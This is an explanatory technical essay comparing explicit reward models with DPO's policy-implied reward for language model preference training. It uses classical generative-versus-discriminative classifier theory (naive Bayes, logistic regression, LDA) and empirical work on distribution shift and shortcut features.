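# Explicit Reward Models and Policy-Implied Rewards: What the Theory of Generative and Discriminative Estimators Predicts

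## What are an explicit reward model and a policy-implied reward?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first train it to predict a large amount of existing writing, which gives it broad knowledge but no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully, briefly, or truthfully. Much of the later training uses comparisons, in which a judge looks at two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Developers then need a way to use many such marks to make the model write better answers.

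The older solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer trains a separate model to score answers, then trains the language model to write answers that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip the scoring model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. The method, DPO, is still widely used. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, with an edition from September 2026), developers of leading models rely on DPO and its relatives mainly because they are simple to run.

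A model trained with DPO still defines a score for any answer through the probabilities it assigns. DPO and explicit reward modeling therefore both yield a reward function, but the two functions rank unfamiliar answers differently. Statisticians have long compared two kinds of classifier that at first glance resemble these two rewards. Generative estimators model the distribution of inputs within each class and derive the label by Bayes' rule, while discriminative estimators model the probability of the label given the input. Whether the theory of these estimators predicts when DPO's reward fails depends on exactly what the two rewards are.

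### Responses, policies and preference pairs

The text a user sends is the *prompt*, $x$, and the model's answer is the *response*, $y$. Both consist of *tokens*, the words and word fragments that make up the model's fixed vocabulary. At each position the network computes a *hidden representation*, a long vector $h$ that encodes the text so far. The *unembedding matrix* turns this vector into one number per vocabulary entry, and a normalizing function (softmax) turns those numbers into probabilities for the next token. The probability of a whole response is the product over its tokens,

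$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_k \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}),$$

so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. A language model in this role, as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses, goes by the name *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning.

A *preference pair* is a prompt with two responses, the preferred one $y^+$ and the rejected one $y^-$. Either a person or a model can choose the preferred response. Lambert notes that a strong model chooses it in most of the popular datasets for DPO-style training.

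Learning from pairs requires some link between scores and choices. The standard link comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. If every response has a reward $r(x,y)$, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

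Equal rewards mean a coin flip, a lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 3 means about 95%. Only the difference matters: adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt. (The model is an approximation. It has no room for a judge whose preferences run in a circle, for instance.)

Fitting the rewards by maximum likelihood means minimizing the average over the training pairs of

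$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

This is the loss of logistic regression, applied to a difference of two scores.

### The explicit reward model

An *explicit reward model* is a language model with a small addition, a *linear head*: a vector $u$ with as many entries as the hidden representation. The reward is the dot product of that vector with the hidden representation at the end of the response,

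$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle.$$

Training normally adjusts the whole network along with $u$. The network also produces a hidden representation at every earlier token, but *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the standard recipe discards the outputs at those positions, both in training and in use. Information can therefore affect the score only if the final vector contains it.

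Two-stage RLHF then trains the policy against this score. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, the model before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. One reason for the penalty, given by Rafailov and colleagues, is that the reward model is accurate only near the kind of response it was trained on. The other is that without the penalty a policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

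### Deriving the policy-implied reward

DPO starts from the same objective, but solves it on paper. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximize is the average under $\pi$ of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimization of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference policy:

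$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The normalizer $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimize is just $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not involve $\pi$ at all, and the first reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the optimal policy is $\pi^*$: take the reference policy, multiply each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale. (Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, writes out every intermediate line.)

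As a recipe for computing the policy this is hopeless, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{100}$ responses of only twenty tokens. What Rafailov and colleagues did was run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

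The intractable term is still there. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Dropping that term and putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown optimum leaves the *policy-implied reward*, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities:

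$$r_{\text{implied}}(x,y) = \beta\,\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr].$$

The DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with this reward in the place of the linear head's output:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(r_{\text{implied}}(x,y^+) - r_{\text{implied}}(x,y^-)\bigr).$$

A response's implied reward is positive if training made the response more probable than it was under the reference policy, and negative if training made it less probable.

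Rafailov and colleagues prove that, in one sense, dropping $Z(x)$ loses nothing. Rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and every such family of rewards has exactly one member of the log-ratio form, provided the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability. This result concerns which rewards a policy could express if it could be any distribution. It does not show that gradient descent on a finite set of pairs, in a real network, produces the same ranking whether it trains an explicit reward model or a policy.

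The log-ratio form also constrains the rewards, unlike the linear head. Because the policy's probabilities sum to one, the implied rewards for a prompt satisfy $\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_{\text{implied}}(x,y)/\beta} = 1$, so raising the rewards of some responses must lower the rewards of others.

The identity also applies outside DPO. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies it to a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The log-ratio between that model and its earlier checkpoint recovers the reward it was trained on, up to a positive scale and a per-prompt constant. Strictly, this holds only if the policy has reached the optimum. Otherwise, the log-ratio is still a reward function, but not necessarily the one used in training.

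### One pair, worked through

Take $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original DPO experiments. Suppose the preferred response has log-probability −40 under the trained policy and −45 under the reference policy, and the rejected response has −52 and −50. Then

$$r_{\text{implied}}(x,y^+) = 0.1 \times (-40 + 45) = 0.5, \qquad r_{\text{implied}}(x,y^-) = 0.1 \times (-52 + 50) = -0.2.$$

The difference is 0.7, which gives a preference probability of $\sigma(0.7) \approx 0.67$ and a loss of $-\log 0.67 \approx 0.40$. Before training, the policy and the reference policy are normally the same model, so every implied reward is zero, the preference probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Training has therefore lowered the loss on this pair.

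The preferred response is now about 150 times as likely as it was, and the rejected one about a seventh as likely. But the preferred response still has a probability of only $e^{-40}$, or roughly four in a billion billion, so a high implied reward does not mean that the policy is likely to write the response. A low loss also does not mean that the preferred response became more probable. If both of the policy's log-probabilities were 10 lower, the rewards would be −0.5 and −1.2, and both responses would be less likely than they were originally, but the difference between the rewards and the loss would be the same.

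An explicit reward model could give this pair the same two scores, and the loss would be identical. It could also start from the same language model and train on the same data. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this case, in which the two differ only in how they compute the reward from the network. The explicit model takes one dot product with the final hidden representation. The policy-implied reward sums a log-ratio at every token, and each log-ratio depends on the probability of the specific token that appears there. Scoring a response this way requires running both the trained policy and the reference policy. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, computes the policy-implied reward this way but omits the factor $\beta$, which cannot change a ranking.

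In practice the match is often looser, because the two kinds of training tend to work best at different settings. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained their explicit models for one pass over the data. They trained their DPO models for two passes, with a fifth of the explicit models' learning rate and $\beta = 0.03$.

### Ranking accuracy and kinds of shift

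The usual measure of a reward is *ranking accuracy*, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half, so a reward that gives every response the same score gets 0.5. The measure ignores margins, so the pair above would still count as one correct ranking if the difference were 7 or 0.007. It is also fairly lenient, since picking the best of several candidates is harder than ordering two. On RMGAP, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the stronger explicit models, averages 70% accuracy on pairs and 49% when choosing from a larger set (best-of-N accuracy).

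Held-out pairs can resemble the training pairs or differ from them in several ways. Lin and colleagues distinguish *prompt shift*, where the test prompts come from a different distribution, from *response shift*, where the prompts stay the same but the responses come from elsewhere, such as a newer version of the model. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, had already measured the two separately for an explicit reward model that scores summaries. They translated English prompts, responses or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3% on the English originals, 70.3% with only the prompts translated, 65.7% with only the responses translated and 64.4% with both. Unfamiliar responses therefore lowered accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did, at least for this model, though some of the loss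 may come from errors in the machine translation.

Razin and colleagues classify shifts by meaning instead. In a *token-level shift*, the test responses mean the same as training responses but use different words or another language. In a *domain shift*, the prompts and responses concern a different kind of task. For models trained on general chat, the token-level shifts were paraphrases and French and Spanish translations of the chat responses, and the domain shifts were mathematics and code. The labels depend on the training data. For models trained on mathematics, a second mathematics benchmark was the token-level shift and the chat data became the domain shift.

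The two schemes overlap. LeVine and colleagues' translated responses are both a response shift and a token-level shift, and testing on an entirely different dataset usually combines all the shifts. A newer scheme in *TPO* (2026) adds changes in which groups of people supply the preferences and changes in the preferences themselves. The four shifts above don't cover the latter, because in all of them the standard for a good answer stays the same.

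### Where the reward meets unfamiliar responses

If rewards only ever scored text like their training data, none of this would matter much. But most uses take them elsewhere.

A policy-implied reward can be used to label new data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, had a DPO-trained model write several responses to each prompt, scored them with the model's own implied reward, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest for another round of DPO. With some corrections, this raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of instruction following, by 8 points for one base model and 9 for another. The corrections were important because the uncorrected reward was so biased towards long answers that the winning responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. UltraFeedback, the dataset of GPT-4-labelled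 preferences used in the first round of DPO, had almost no such skew.

Developers also use rewards to choose among sampled responses. In *best-of-N* sampling, a system draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. In rejection sampling, the developer trains on the highest-reward responses, typically chosen from 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt, according to Lambert. Both methods tend to select responses that the reward overrates.

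Steering training is the most demanding use of a reward, because the responses being scored change as the policy changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the *reward-model generalization gap* as the difference between how well a reward predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the responses of the optimized policy. Optimization pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including styles and loopholes that were rare in the preference data. This problem applies to policy-implied rewards as well as explicit ones. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes responses, which are scored token by token using a teacher model's probabilities. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) shows that this score has essentially the same form as DPO's implied reward.

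Plain DPO has no separate scorer to replace if the ranking is poor, since the reward and the policy are the same network. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues found that their DPO policy performed better than an RLHF policy when they switched from summarizing Reddit posts to summarizing news articles. They considered this only initial evidence, and listed how DPO generalizes compared with an explicit reward function among their open questions.

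## What does classical theory say about generative and discriminative estimators?

An email filter might sort messages into class A (spam) and class B (everything else). It uses $n$ yes-or-no features of each message, such as whether the word "invoice" appears, and learns from $m$ labelled messages. Here $x$ is the whole input and $y$ is its label, as is standard in statistics, so $y$ no longer means a response.

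A generative estimator fits $p(x \mid y)$ and $p(y)$, whose product is proportional to $p(y \mid x)$, while a discriminative estimator fits $p(y \mid x)$ directly.

### Naive Bayes and logistic regression

With $n$ yes-or-no features there are $2^n$ possible messages, far too many to estimate a probability for each. Naive Bayes, the simplest generative classifier, gets around this by assuming that the features are independent within each class. It then needs one probability per feature and class, which it finds by counting: the share of spam messages containing "invoice" estimates the probability of that word in spam. To classify a new message it adds up the evidence,

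$$\log\frac{p(A \mid x)}{p(B \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{p(x_i \mid A)}{p(x_i \mid B)},$$

and answers A if the total is positive. Each term in the sum can take only two values, so the whole expression has the form $\theta + \sum_i w_i x_i$, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant.

Logistic regression, the discriminative counterpart of naive Bayes, has the same form, $p(A \mid x) = \sigma(\theta + \sum_i w_i x_i)$, but it fits all the weights together to maximize the probability of the training labels given the inputs. Naive Bayes fits each weight separately, without using the other features.

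### A cue that appears twice

The difference matters when features overlap. Suppose one cue is three times as likely in A as in B, and the data record it in two identical columns. Another, independent cue is five times as likely in B as in A. The classes are equally common, and a message contains both cues.

The true odds of A to B are 3 to 5, so the right answer is B, with probability 62.5%. Naive Bayes multiplies in the factor of 3 once per column, which gives odds of 9 to 5, so it predicts A with probability 64%. More data will not help, because the error comes from treating the two columns as independent and remains even if every ratio is estimated perfectly. Logistic regression can give each column half the weight, $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 3$, and recover the true odds.

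Duplicating a cue can make naive Bayes less accurate. Suppose the first cue appears in 75% of A and 25% of B, and the second in 1/6 of A and 5/6 of B, so that a cue's absence is as informative as its presence. The best rule always follows the second cue, which is stronger, and is wrong 17% of the time. Naive Bayes counts the first cue twice, so it always follows that one instead and is wrong 25% of the time.

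A false independence assumption doesn't always reduce accuracy, though. If the rival cue had a ratio of 10, naive Bayes would compute odds of 9 to 10 when the true odds are 3 to 10. Both favor the same class, so naive Bayes would still classify correctly even though its probability estimate would be far off.

### Ng and Jordan's theorems

*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compared logistic regression with naive Bayes and showed that the generative classifier, naive Bayes, can be more accurate when training data is limited, even though logistic regression generally does better with enough data. Most researchers at the time thought discriminative classifiers were almost always preferable. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, had argued that modelling the inputs means solving a harder problem on the way to an easier one.

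They show that as the amount of data grows without limit, logistic regression's error converges to that of the best possible weighted-sum rule. Naive Bayes also converges to a weighted-sum rule, but not necessarily the best one, so its limiting error is equal or higher. In the duplicated-cue example, it is strictly higher.

With limited data the comparison can reverse. For logistic regression, standard learning theory bounds the excess over the limiting error by a quantity of order

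$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}\log\frac{m}{n}}.$$

Keeping this below a fixed level requires a number of examples proportional to the number of features, $m = O(n)$, and in the worst case that many are necessary.

For naive Bayes, Ng and Jordan prove that $O(\log n)$ examples can be enough. The argument starts from the fact that every parameter is a simple proportion. After $m$ examples of a class, the chance that one estimated proportion is off by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\epsilon^2 m}$. There are $2n$ such proportions, so the chance that any of them is off is at most $4n\,e^{-2\epsilon^2 m}$. Setting this equal to a tolerated failure rate $\delta$ gives

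$$m = \frac{\log(4n/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a thousand features require about 565 examples per class, and a million features require only about 910.

Accurate parameters are not yet accurate decisions, because the classifier adds up $n$ terms and the small errors can add up too. Still, the estimated classifier gives a different answer from the limiting one only if the limiting total is close to zero. Ng and Jordan define $G(\tau)$ as the probability that the limiting classifier is right about an example but with a total within $\tau n$ of zero. The error of naive Bayes then exceeds its limit by at most

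$$G\!\left(O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\log n}{m}}\right)\right).$$

The $\log n$ result requires $G$ to be small, meaning that few examples are close calls. If a constant fraction of the features carry information about the label, the expected total grows in proportion to $n$, which helps keep $G$ small. If the features are also independent within each class, close calls become exponentially rare as $n$ grows. Independence isn't necessary, but the result could fail if the features are so strongly correlated that the total often lands near zero despite its large average. The theorem also assumes that neither class is vanishingly rare and that no feature is almost always present or almost always absent in a class.

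Together the two rates suggest what Ng and Jordan call two regimes. Naive Bayes does better on small training sets, where it is already near its large-sample error, and logistic regression overtakes it as the training set grows. The theorems allow this crossing but do not guarantee it. Ng and Jordan tested for it on 15 standard datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits into training and test data, and found it in most of them. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mainly on datasets too small to show the large-sample behaviour.

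### Where the speed comes from

Some of this advantage does not come from being generative. *The Efficiency of Logistic Regression Compared to Normal Discriminant Analysis* (Efron, 1975) studied the case where the generative model is correct, meaning that the inputs in each class follow a normal distribution, with different means and a shared covariance matrix. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) estimates those means and that matrix and derives the decision rule from them. Efron found that logistic regression is typically one half to two thirds as efficient as LDA, so it needs about 1.5 to 2 times as many examples to get equally close to the best rule. That factor is small compared with the difference between $n$ and $\log n$.

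Ng and Jordan attribute the contrast to the covariance matrix. Efron's version of LDA estimates all the correlations between features, and with fewer than about $n$ examples the estimated matrix is not invertible. Naive Bayes sets the correlations to zero. The logarithmic rate therefore comes from assuming independence, and there is no obvious reason to expect it from a generative model that does not make such an assumption.

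Xue and Titterington (2008) make the same point in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*. They argue that naive Bayes and logistic regression are poorly matched because only naive Bayes assumes independence, so conclusions from comparing them may not apply to generative and discriminative classifiers in general. They reran the experiments on the 15 datasets. Of the eight with continuous features, they found two regimes in all eight when LDA ignored correlations, but in only six when it estimated them. They found two regimes in three of the seven datasets with discrete features.

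They also simulated 16 datasets. Where the data matched LDA's assumptions, LDA was at least as good as logistic regression at every training size, so the error curves did not cross. Where the data departed furthest from normality, logistic regression had the lower error at large training sizes, and LDA showed no convincing advantage at small ones. These simulations are weak evidence about the rates because they used only two features, and $n$ and $\log n$ hardly differ at $n = 2$. They do support Xue and Titterington's practical conclusion that the choice between LDA and logistic regression should depend on how much one trusts the model of the inputs.

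Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, fixed a different weakness in the 2001 analysis, which treats logistic regression as if it minimized the number of training mistakes. Real implementations minimize the logistic loss. Zheng and colleagues prove that a small excess in logistic loss implies a small excess in classification error. They use this to recover the sample requirements of $O(n)$ for logistic regression and $O(\log n)$ for naive Bayes, for any fixed number of classes. The logistic regression result assumes that a linear rule comes close to the best achievable loss, which they argue is reasonable when the features come from a large pre-trained network.

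They tested this on seven pre-trained vision models, freezing each network and training only the final classifier on two image datasets. Naive Bayes approached its limiting error faster in all 14 combinations of model and dataset. But it was the better classifier on small samples in only about half of them, mostly those where the network had learned from labelled or captioned images.

Their measurements also suggest that the theorem doesn't explain the fast convergence. Zheng and colleagues bound the probability of a close call by a ratio that shrinks as $n$ grows, and they report its constants for each network. Even for CLIP, the most favourable network, the bound drops below 1 only at roughly 150,000 features, and these networks have at most about two thousand. The experiments agree with the theory, but the theory doesn't guarantee fast convergence at this scale.

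### Do the two regimes survive in neural text classifiers?

There is no comparable theorem for neural networks that read text, only experiments. *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues, 2017) compared two classifiers built on the same kind of recurrent network. The discriminative one read a document and predicted its label. The generative one predicted the document word by word given each possible label, and picked the label under which the document was most probable. With full training sets, the discriminative network was more accurate on all six datasets, for example 59.6% against 52.7% on five-star Yelp reviews. With 5 to 1,000 examples per class, the generative network did better in almost all cases on five of the six datasets. This is the same pattern as in 2001, even though these models make no independence assumption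 about words.

In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with transformers, the architecture of current language models. They trained five kinds of classifier from scratch on nine datasets, at seven sample sizes and three model sizes, for 2,835 runs in all. The outcome depended on model size. With one layer, every method was near chance on small samples and only the discriminative encoder improved with more data, so the two regimes did not appear. With twelve layers, the generative classifiers led on small samples, and their lead shrank as data grew. With all the data, the best twelve-layer model was one trained to fill in masked words, which is neither clearly generative nor clearly discriminative.

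### When the test data come from elsewhere

All the theorems above assume that test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, and even the limiting error is defined on that distribution. The theorems therefore don't apply to responses unlike those in the training data, which is where a policy-implied reward fails, if it fails at all.

The duplicated-cue example shows that either classifier can do better after a distribution shift. Suppose the 5-to-1 cue becomes a coin flip after training. Logistic regression, which follows that cue, is now wrong half the time, while naive Bayes is still wrong 25% of the time. If the duplicated cue becomes a coin flip instead, naive Bayes is wrong half the time and logistic regression is still wrong 17% of the time. The classifiers' errors on the training distribution don't indicate which cue will change.

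It helps to ask which part of the distribution stays fixed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) distinguishes three cases:

- In prior probability shift, the classes become more or less common but $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same. A generative classifier only needs the new class frequencies. (Given those, logistic regression only needs a new constant term, so this is a modest advantage.)
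- In covariate shift, the inputs change but $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. This is what a discriminative estimator models, though weights fitted in one region of inputs can still be wrong in another if the true relation is not a weighted sum.
- In concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes, as when a cue stops working.

*Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) relates prior shift and covariate shift to the direction of causation. Prior shift is natural when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift is natural when the input causes the label. Token-level and domain shifts both look most like covariate shift, because a judge's preference depends on the responses and the standard for a good answer stays fixed. On this classification alone, one might expect the discriminative estimator to perform better under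 both.

Yogatama and colleagues report the largest advantage for generative classifiers. They trained each network on one class at a time, without returning to earlier classes. On a 14-class dataset, the discriminative network ended at 8.3% accuracy, close to chance, and the generative one at 95.7%. The discriminative network had learned to answer with whichever class it saw last. But this failure comes from the sequential training and has little bearing on unfamiliar inputs.

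### Shortcut features

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested classifiers directly on unfamiliar inputs. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for the wrong reason. In the CelebA photographs, the task is to detect blond hair, but blond men are rare, so a classifier can do well by detecting whether the person is a man. The study used four image benchmarks and one text benchmark, and every model was trained from scratch and tuned without any information about how the test data differed from the training data.

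For images, the generative classifier was a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. It chose the label that helped it remove noise best. For text, the classifier was a small language model that read a label token and then predicted the comment. The table gives percent accuracy on test data similar to the training data, followed by accuracy under distribution shift. The shifted accuracy is measured on data from a new hospital for Camelyon17 and on the group of examples with the lowest accuracy for the other datasets.

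| Benchmark | Task | Discriminative | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | bird type, with misleading backgrounds | 88.8 → 32.2 | 96.8 → 79.4 |
| CelebA | blond hair | 92.4 → 50.5 | 91.2 → 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | tumours in tissue slides | 95.2 → 78.3 | 98.3 → 90.8 |
| FMoW | land use in satellite images | 51.1 → 27.5 | 62.8 → 35.8 |
| CivilComments | toxic comments (text) | 90.6 → 53.3 | 79.8 → 61.4 |

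The generative classifier did better under distribution shift on all five benchmarks. It also beat three discriminative methods designed to resist shortcuts, although only narrowly on CelebA (69.4% to 68.9%). On the text benchmark, it scored 8 points higher under shift but 11 points lower on in-distribution data.

Li and colleagues attribute the generative network's advantage to its training signal. Once a discriminative network can classify most training examples by the shortcut, its loss on them is nearly zero, so those examples do little to make it learn anything else. A generative network has to predict the whole input, so it continues to get a training signal from them. Their measurements on the text benchmark fit this account, since the discriminative gradient on examples that follow the shortcut soon vanished while the generative gradient did not.

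Another of their experiments on that benchmark is especially relevant to language models. It moved the label token from the start of the sequence to the end, so the same network learned to predict the text and then the label given the text. Worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% when the network predicted only the label and 61.4% when the label came first. The benefit therefore came from scoring the text under each label rather than from learning to model text alone.

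Li and colleagues tested the limits of this advantage with synthetic data. Each example has a core feature, normally distributed around +1 or −1 depending on the class; a shortcut feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time; and about a thousand noise features. When the core feature's standard deviation was 0.15, LDA barely used the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression relied on it until it had thousands. At 0.6, LDA was consistently worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data.

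Part of the reason is that LDA weights each independent feature by the difference between the class means divided by the variance. For the core feature this is $2/0.15^2 \approx 89$ in the first case and $2/0.6^2 \approx 5.6$ in the second. The shortcut contributes about 4.4 in both cases, which is negligible next to 89 but comparable to 5.6. The correct contribution would be $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$, so LDA gives the shortcut twice the weight it should, because it treats a two-valued feature as normally distributed. This is the same kind of error as counting a cue twice, but it comes from assuming the wrong distribution rather than from wrongly assuming independence.

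### Changes in surface form

Besides changing shortcuts, a shift can change a photograph's appearance while leaving everything that identifies its subject in place, which is closer to a paraphrase. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested this by gradually adding more snow or a stronger cartoon style to images of ImageNet categories. A diffusion classifier lost 10.6 percentage points of accuracy on average, compared with 7 for an ordinary supervised vision transformer and 5 for one that had first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images. The gap widened as the changes became more severe. The generative classifier was thus the more fragile one in this comparison, which covers only two kinds of change and about 12,000 images. A plausible explanation is that it scores every detail of the image, including those that the snow altered.

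Something similar happens with text. Kasa and colleagues corrupted test documents by deleting random tokens or replacing them with random ones, and measured how much corruption lowered each classifier's score by 10%. Among twelve-layer models, the discriminative encoder tolerated 51% deletion and 32% replacement. The generative classifier that predicts text from left to right tolerated 38% and 29%. A generative classifier based on text diffusion, which learns by restoring masked tokens, was the most robust, at 54% and 36%. So the fragility is specific to the left-to-right model, which is also the one that resembles a language model policy. However, random corruption is much cruder than rewording, and a classifier that fails on randomly corrupted text may still handle a fluent paraphrase.

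## Is the policy-implied reward a generative estimator?

Whether an estimator is generative or discriminative depends on what its training fits, so a network that can write text may still learn its reward discriminatively. DPO takes its reward from the probabilities of a model that generates text, but this alone does not make the policy-implied reward generative and the explicit reward model discriminative. In preference learning, the input is a prompt with two responses, and the label is the judge's choice between them. (From here on, $y$ stands for a response again.) A generative estimator would have to model the distribution of the responses given the choice.

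### What the two losses fit

A preference dataset arises in three steps: someone picks a prompt $x$, some process supplies two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a judge chooses. The probability of one record factors in the same way:

$$p(x)\; q(y_1, y_2 \mid x)\; P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, y_1, y_2).$$

The Bradley-Terry loss involves only the last factor. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) formulates training both rewards as maximum likelihood for that factor. Neither loss has a term for $q$, so by the classical definition both rewards are discriminative.

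In the pair worked through earlier, lowering both of the policy's log-probabilities by 10 left the DPO loss unchanged. The same change would raise the loss by 10 for an estimator that did fit the preferred response by maximum likelihood.

The terms "generative" and "discriminative" can be confusing here because reward-model research uses them differently from statistics. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) sorts reward models into discriminative ones, which have a scalar head; generative ones, which use a language model's ability to write; and implicit ones, such as DPO's. In the statistical sense, all three are normally discriminative, because even a model that writes out a verdict is modelling the label given the responses.

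*Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models* (Guo, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses "generative" and "discriminative" in another way. Its "generative likelihood" is the probability that a model assigns to a given answer, which supervised fine-tuning maximizes. Its "discriminative likelihood" is a softmax over all possible answers, where each answer's score is the logarithm of that probability divided by a temperature. At a temperature of 1 the two are identical, because the probabilities already sum to one. Using a generator's probabilities as scores therefore doesn't determine whether an estimator is generative or discriminative.

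### The best case for a generative reading

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) describes reward learning as estimating a distribution. It assumes that a judge has an implicit preference distribution $p^*$ and prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p^*(y_1)/(p^*(y_1)+p^*(y_2))$. This is the Bradley-Terry model with $p^*$ in place of $e^{r}$. The paper proves that the reward with the lowest possible loss satisfies $e^{r(y)} \propto p^*(y)$, provided every pair has some chance of appearing in the data.

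They checked this in a simulation that used numbers between −10 and 10 in place of texts. The judge's $p^*$ had two peaks, and a small network trained on 32,768 comparisons recovered both. If the judge chooses this way and the developer runs DPO, the optimal policy is instead the reweighted reference policy derived earlier, with $p^*$ replacing $e^r$. Their simulations matched this at three values of $\beta$.

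The theorem covers any sufficiently flexible reward trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, so this result doesn't make DPO generative in a way that the explicit reward model is not. The network in the first simulation was itself an explicit reward model. Here $p^*$ is a rule for predicting choices, rescaled to sum to one, and the network learned it from the labels. It is not the distribution of anything in the dataset, since the simulation drew its numbers uniformly and the two peaks existed only in the judge's choices.

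It is also an awkward rule for text. Long texts have low probabilities because there are so many of them. When Dumoulin and colleagues used a language model trained only on long sentences as the judge, it chose short sentences over long ones about 97% of the time. Human judges, if anything, slightly favour longer responses. Dividing each log-probability by the length removes most of this effect, but then the choice probabilities no longer come directly from a distribution over texts.

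Recovering a density from comparisons can also be the goal itself. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) develops a method for doing this, and says that how to learn flexible densities from preference data had remained an open question through two decades of work.

### Building the generative counterpart

A true generative estimator for preferences would fit one distribution, $p^+(y \mid x)$, to the preferred responses and another, $p^-(y \mid x)$, to the rejected ones. One could do this by fine-tuning two copies of a language model, each on its own half of the data. To predict a choice between $y_1$ and $y_2$, suppose that the preferred and the rejected response are independent given the prompt, and that either order is equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives

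$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, y_1, y_2) = \frac{p^+(y_1)\,p^-(y_2)}{p^+(y_1)\,p^-(y_2) + p^+(y_2)\,p^-(y_1)} = \sigma\big(s(y_1) - s(y_2)\big),$$

$$s(y) = \log \frac{p^+(y \mid x)}{p^-(y \mid x)}.$$

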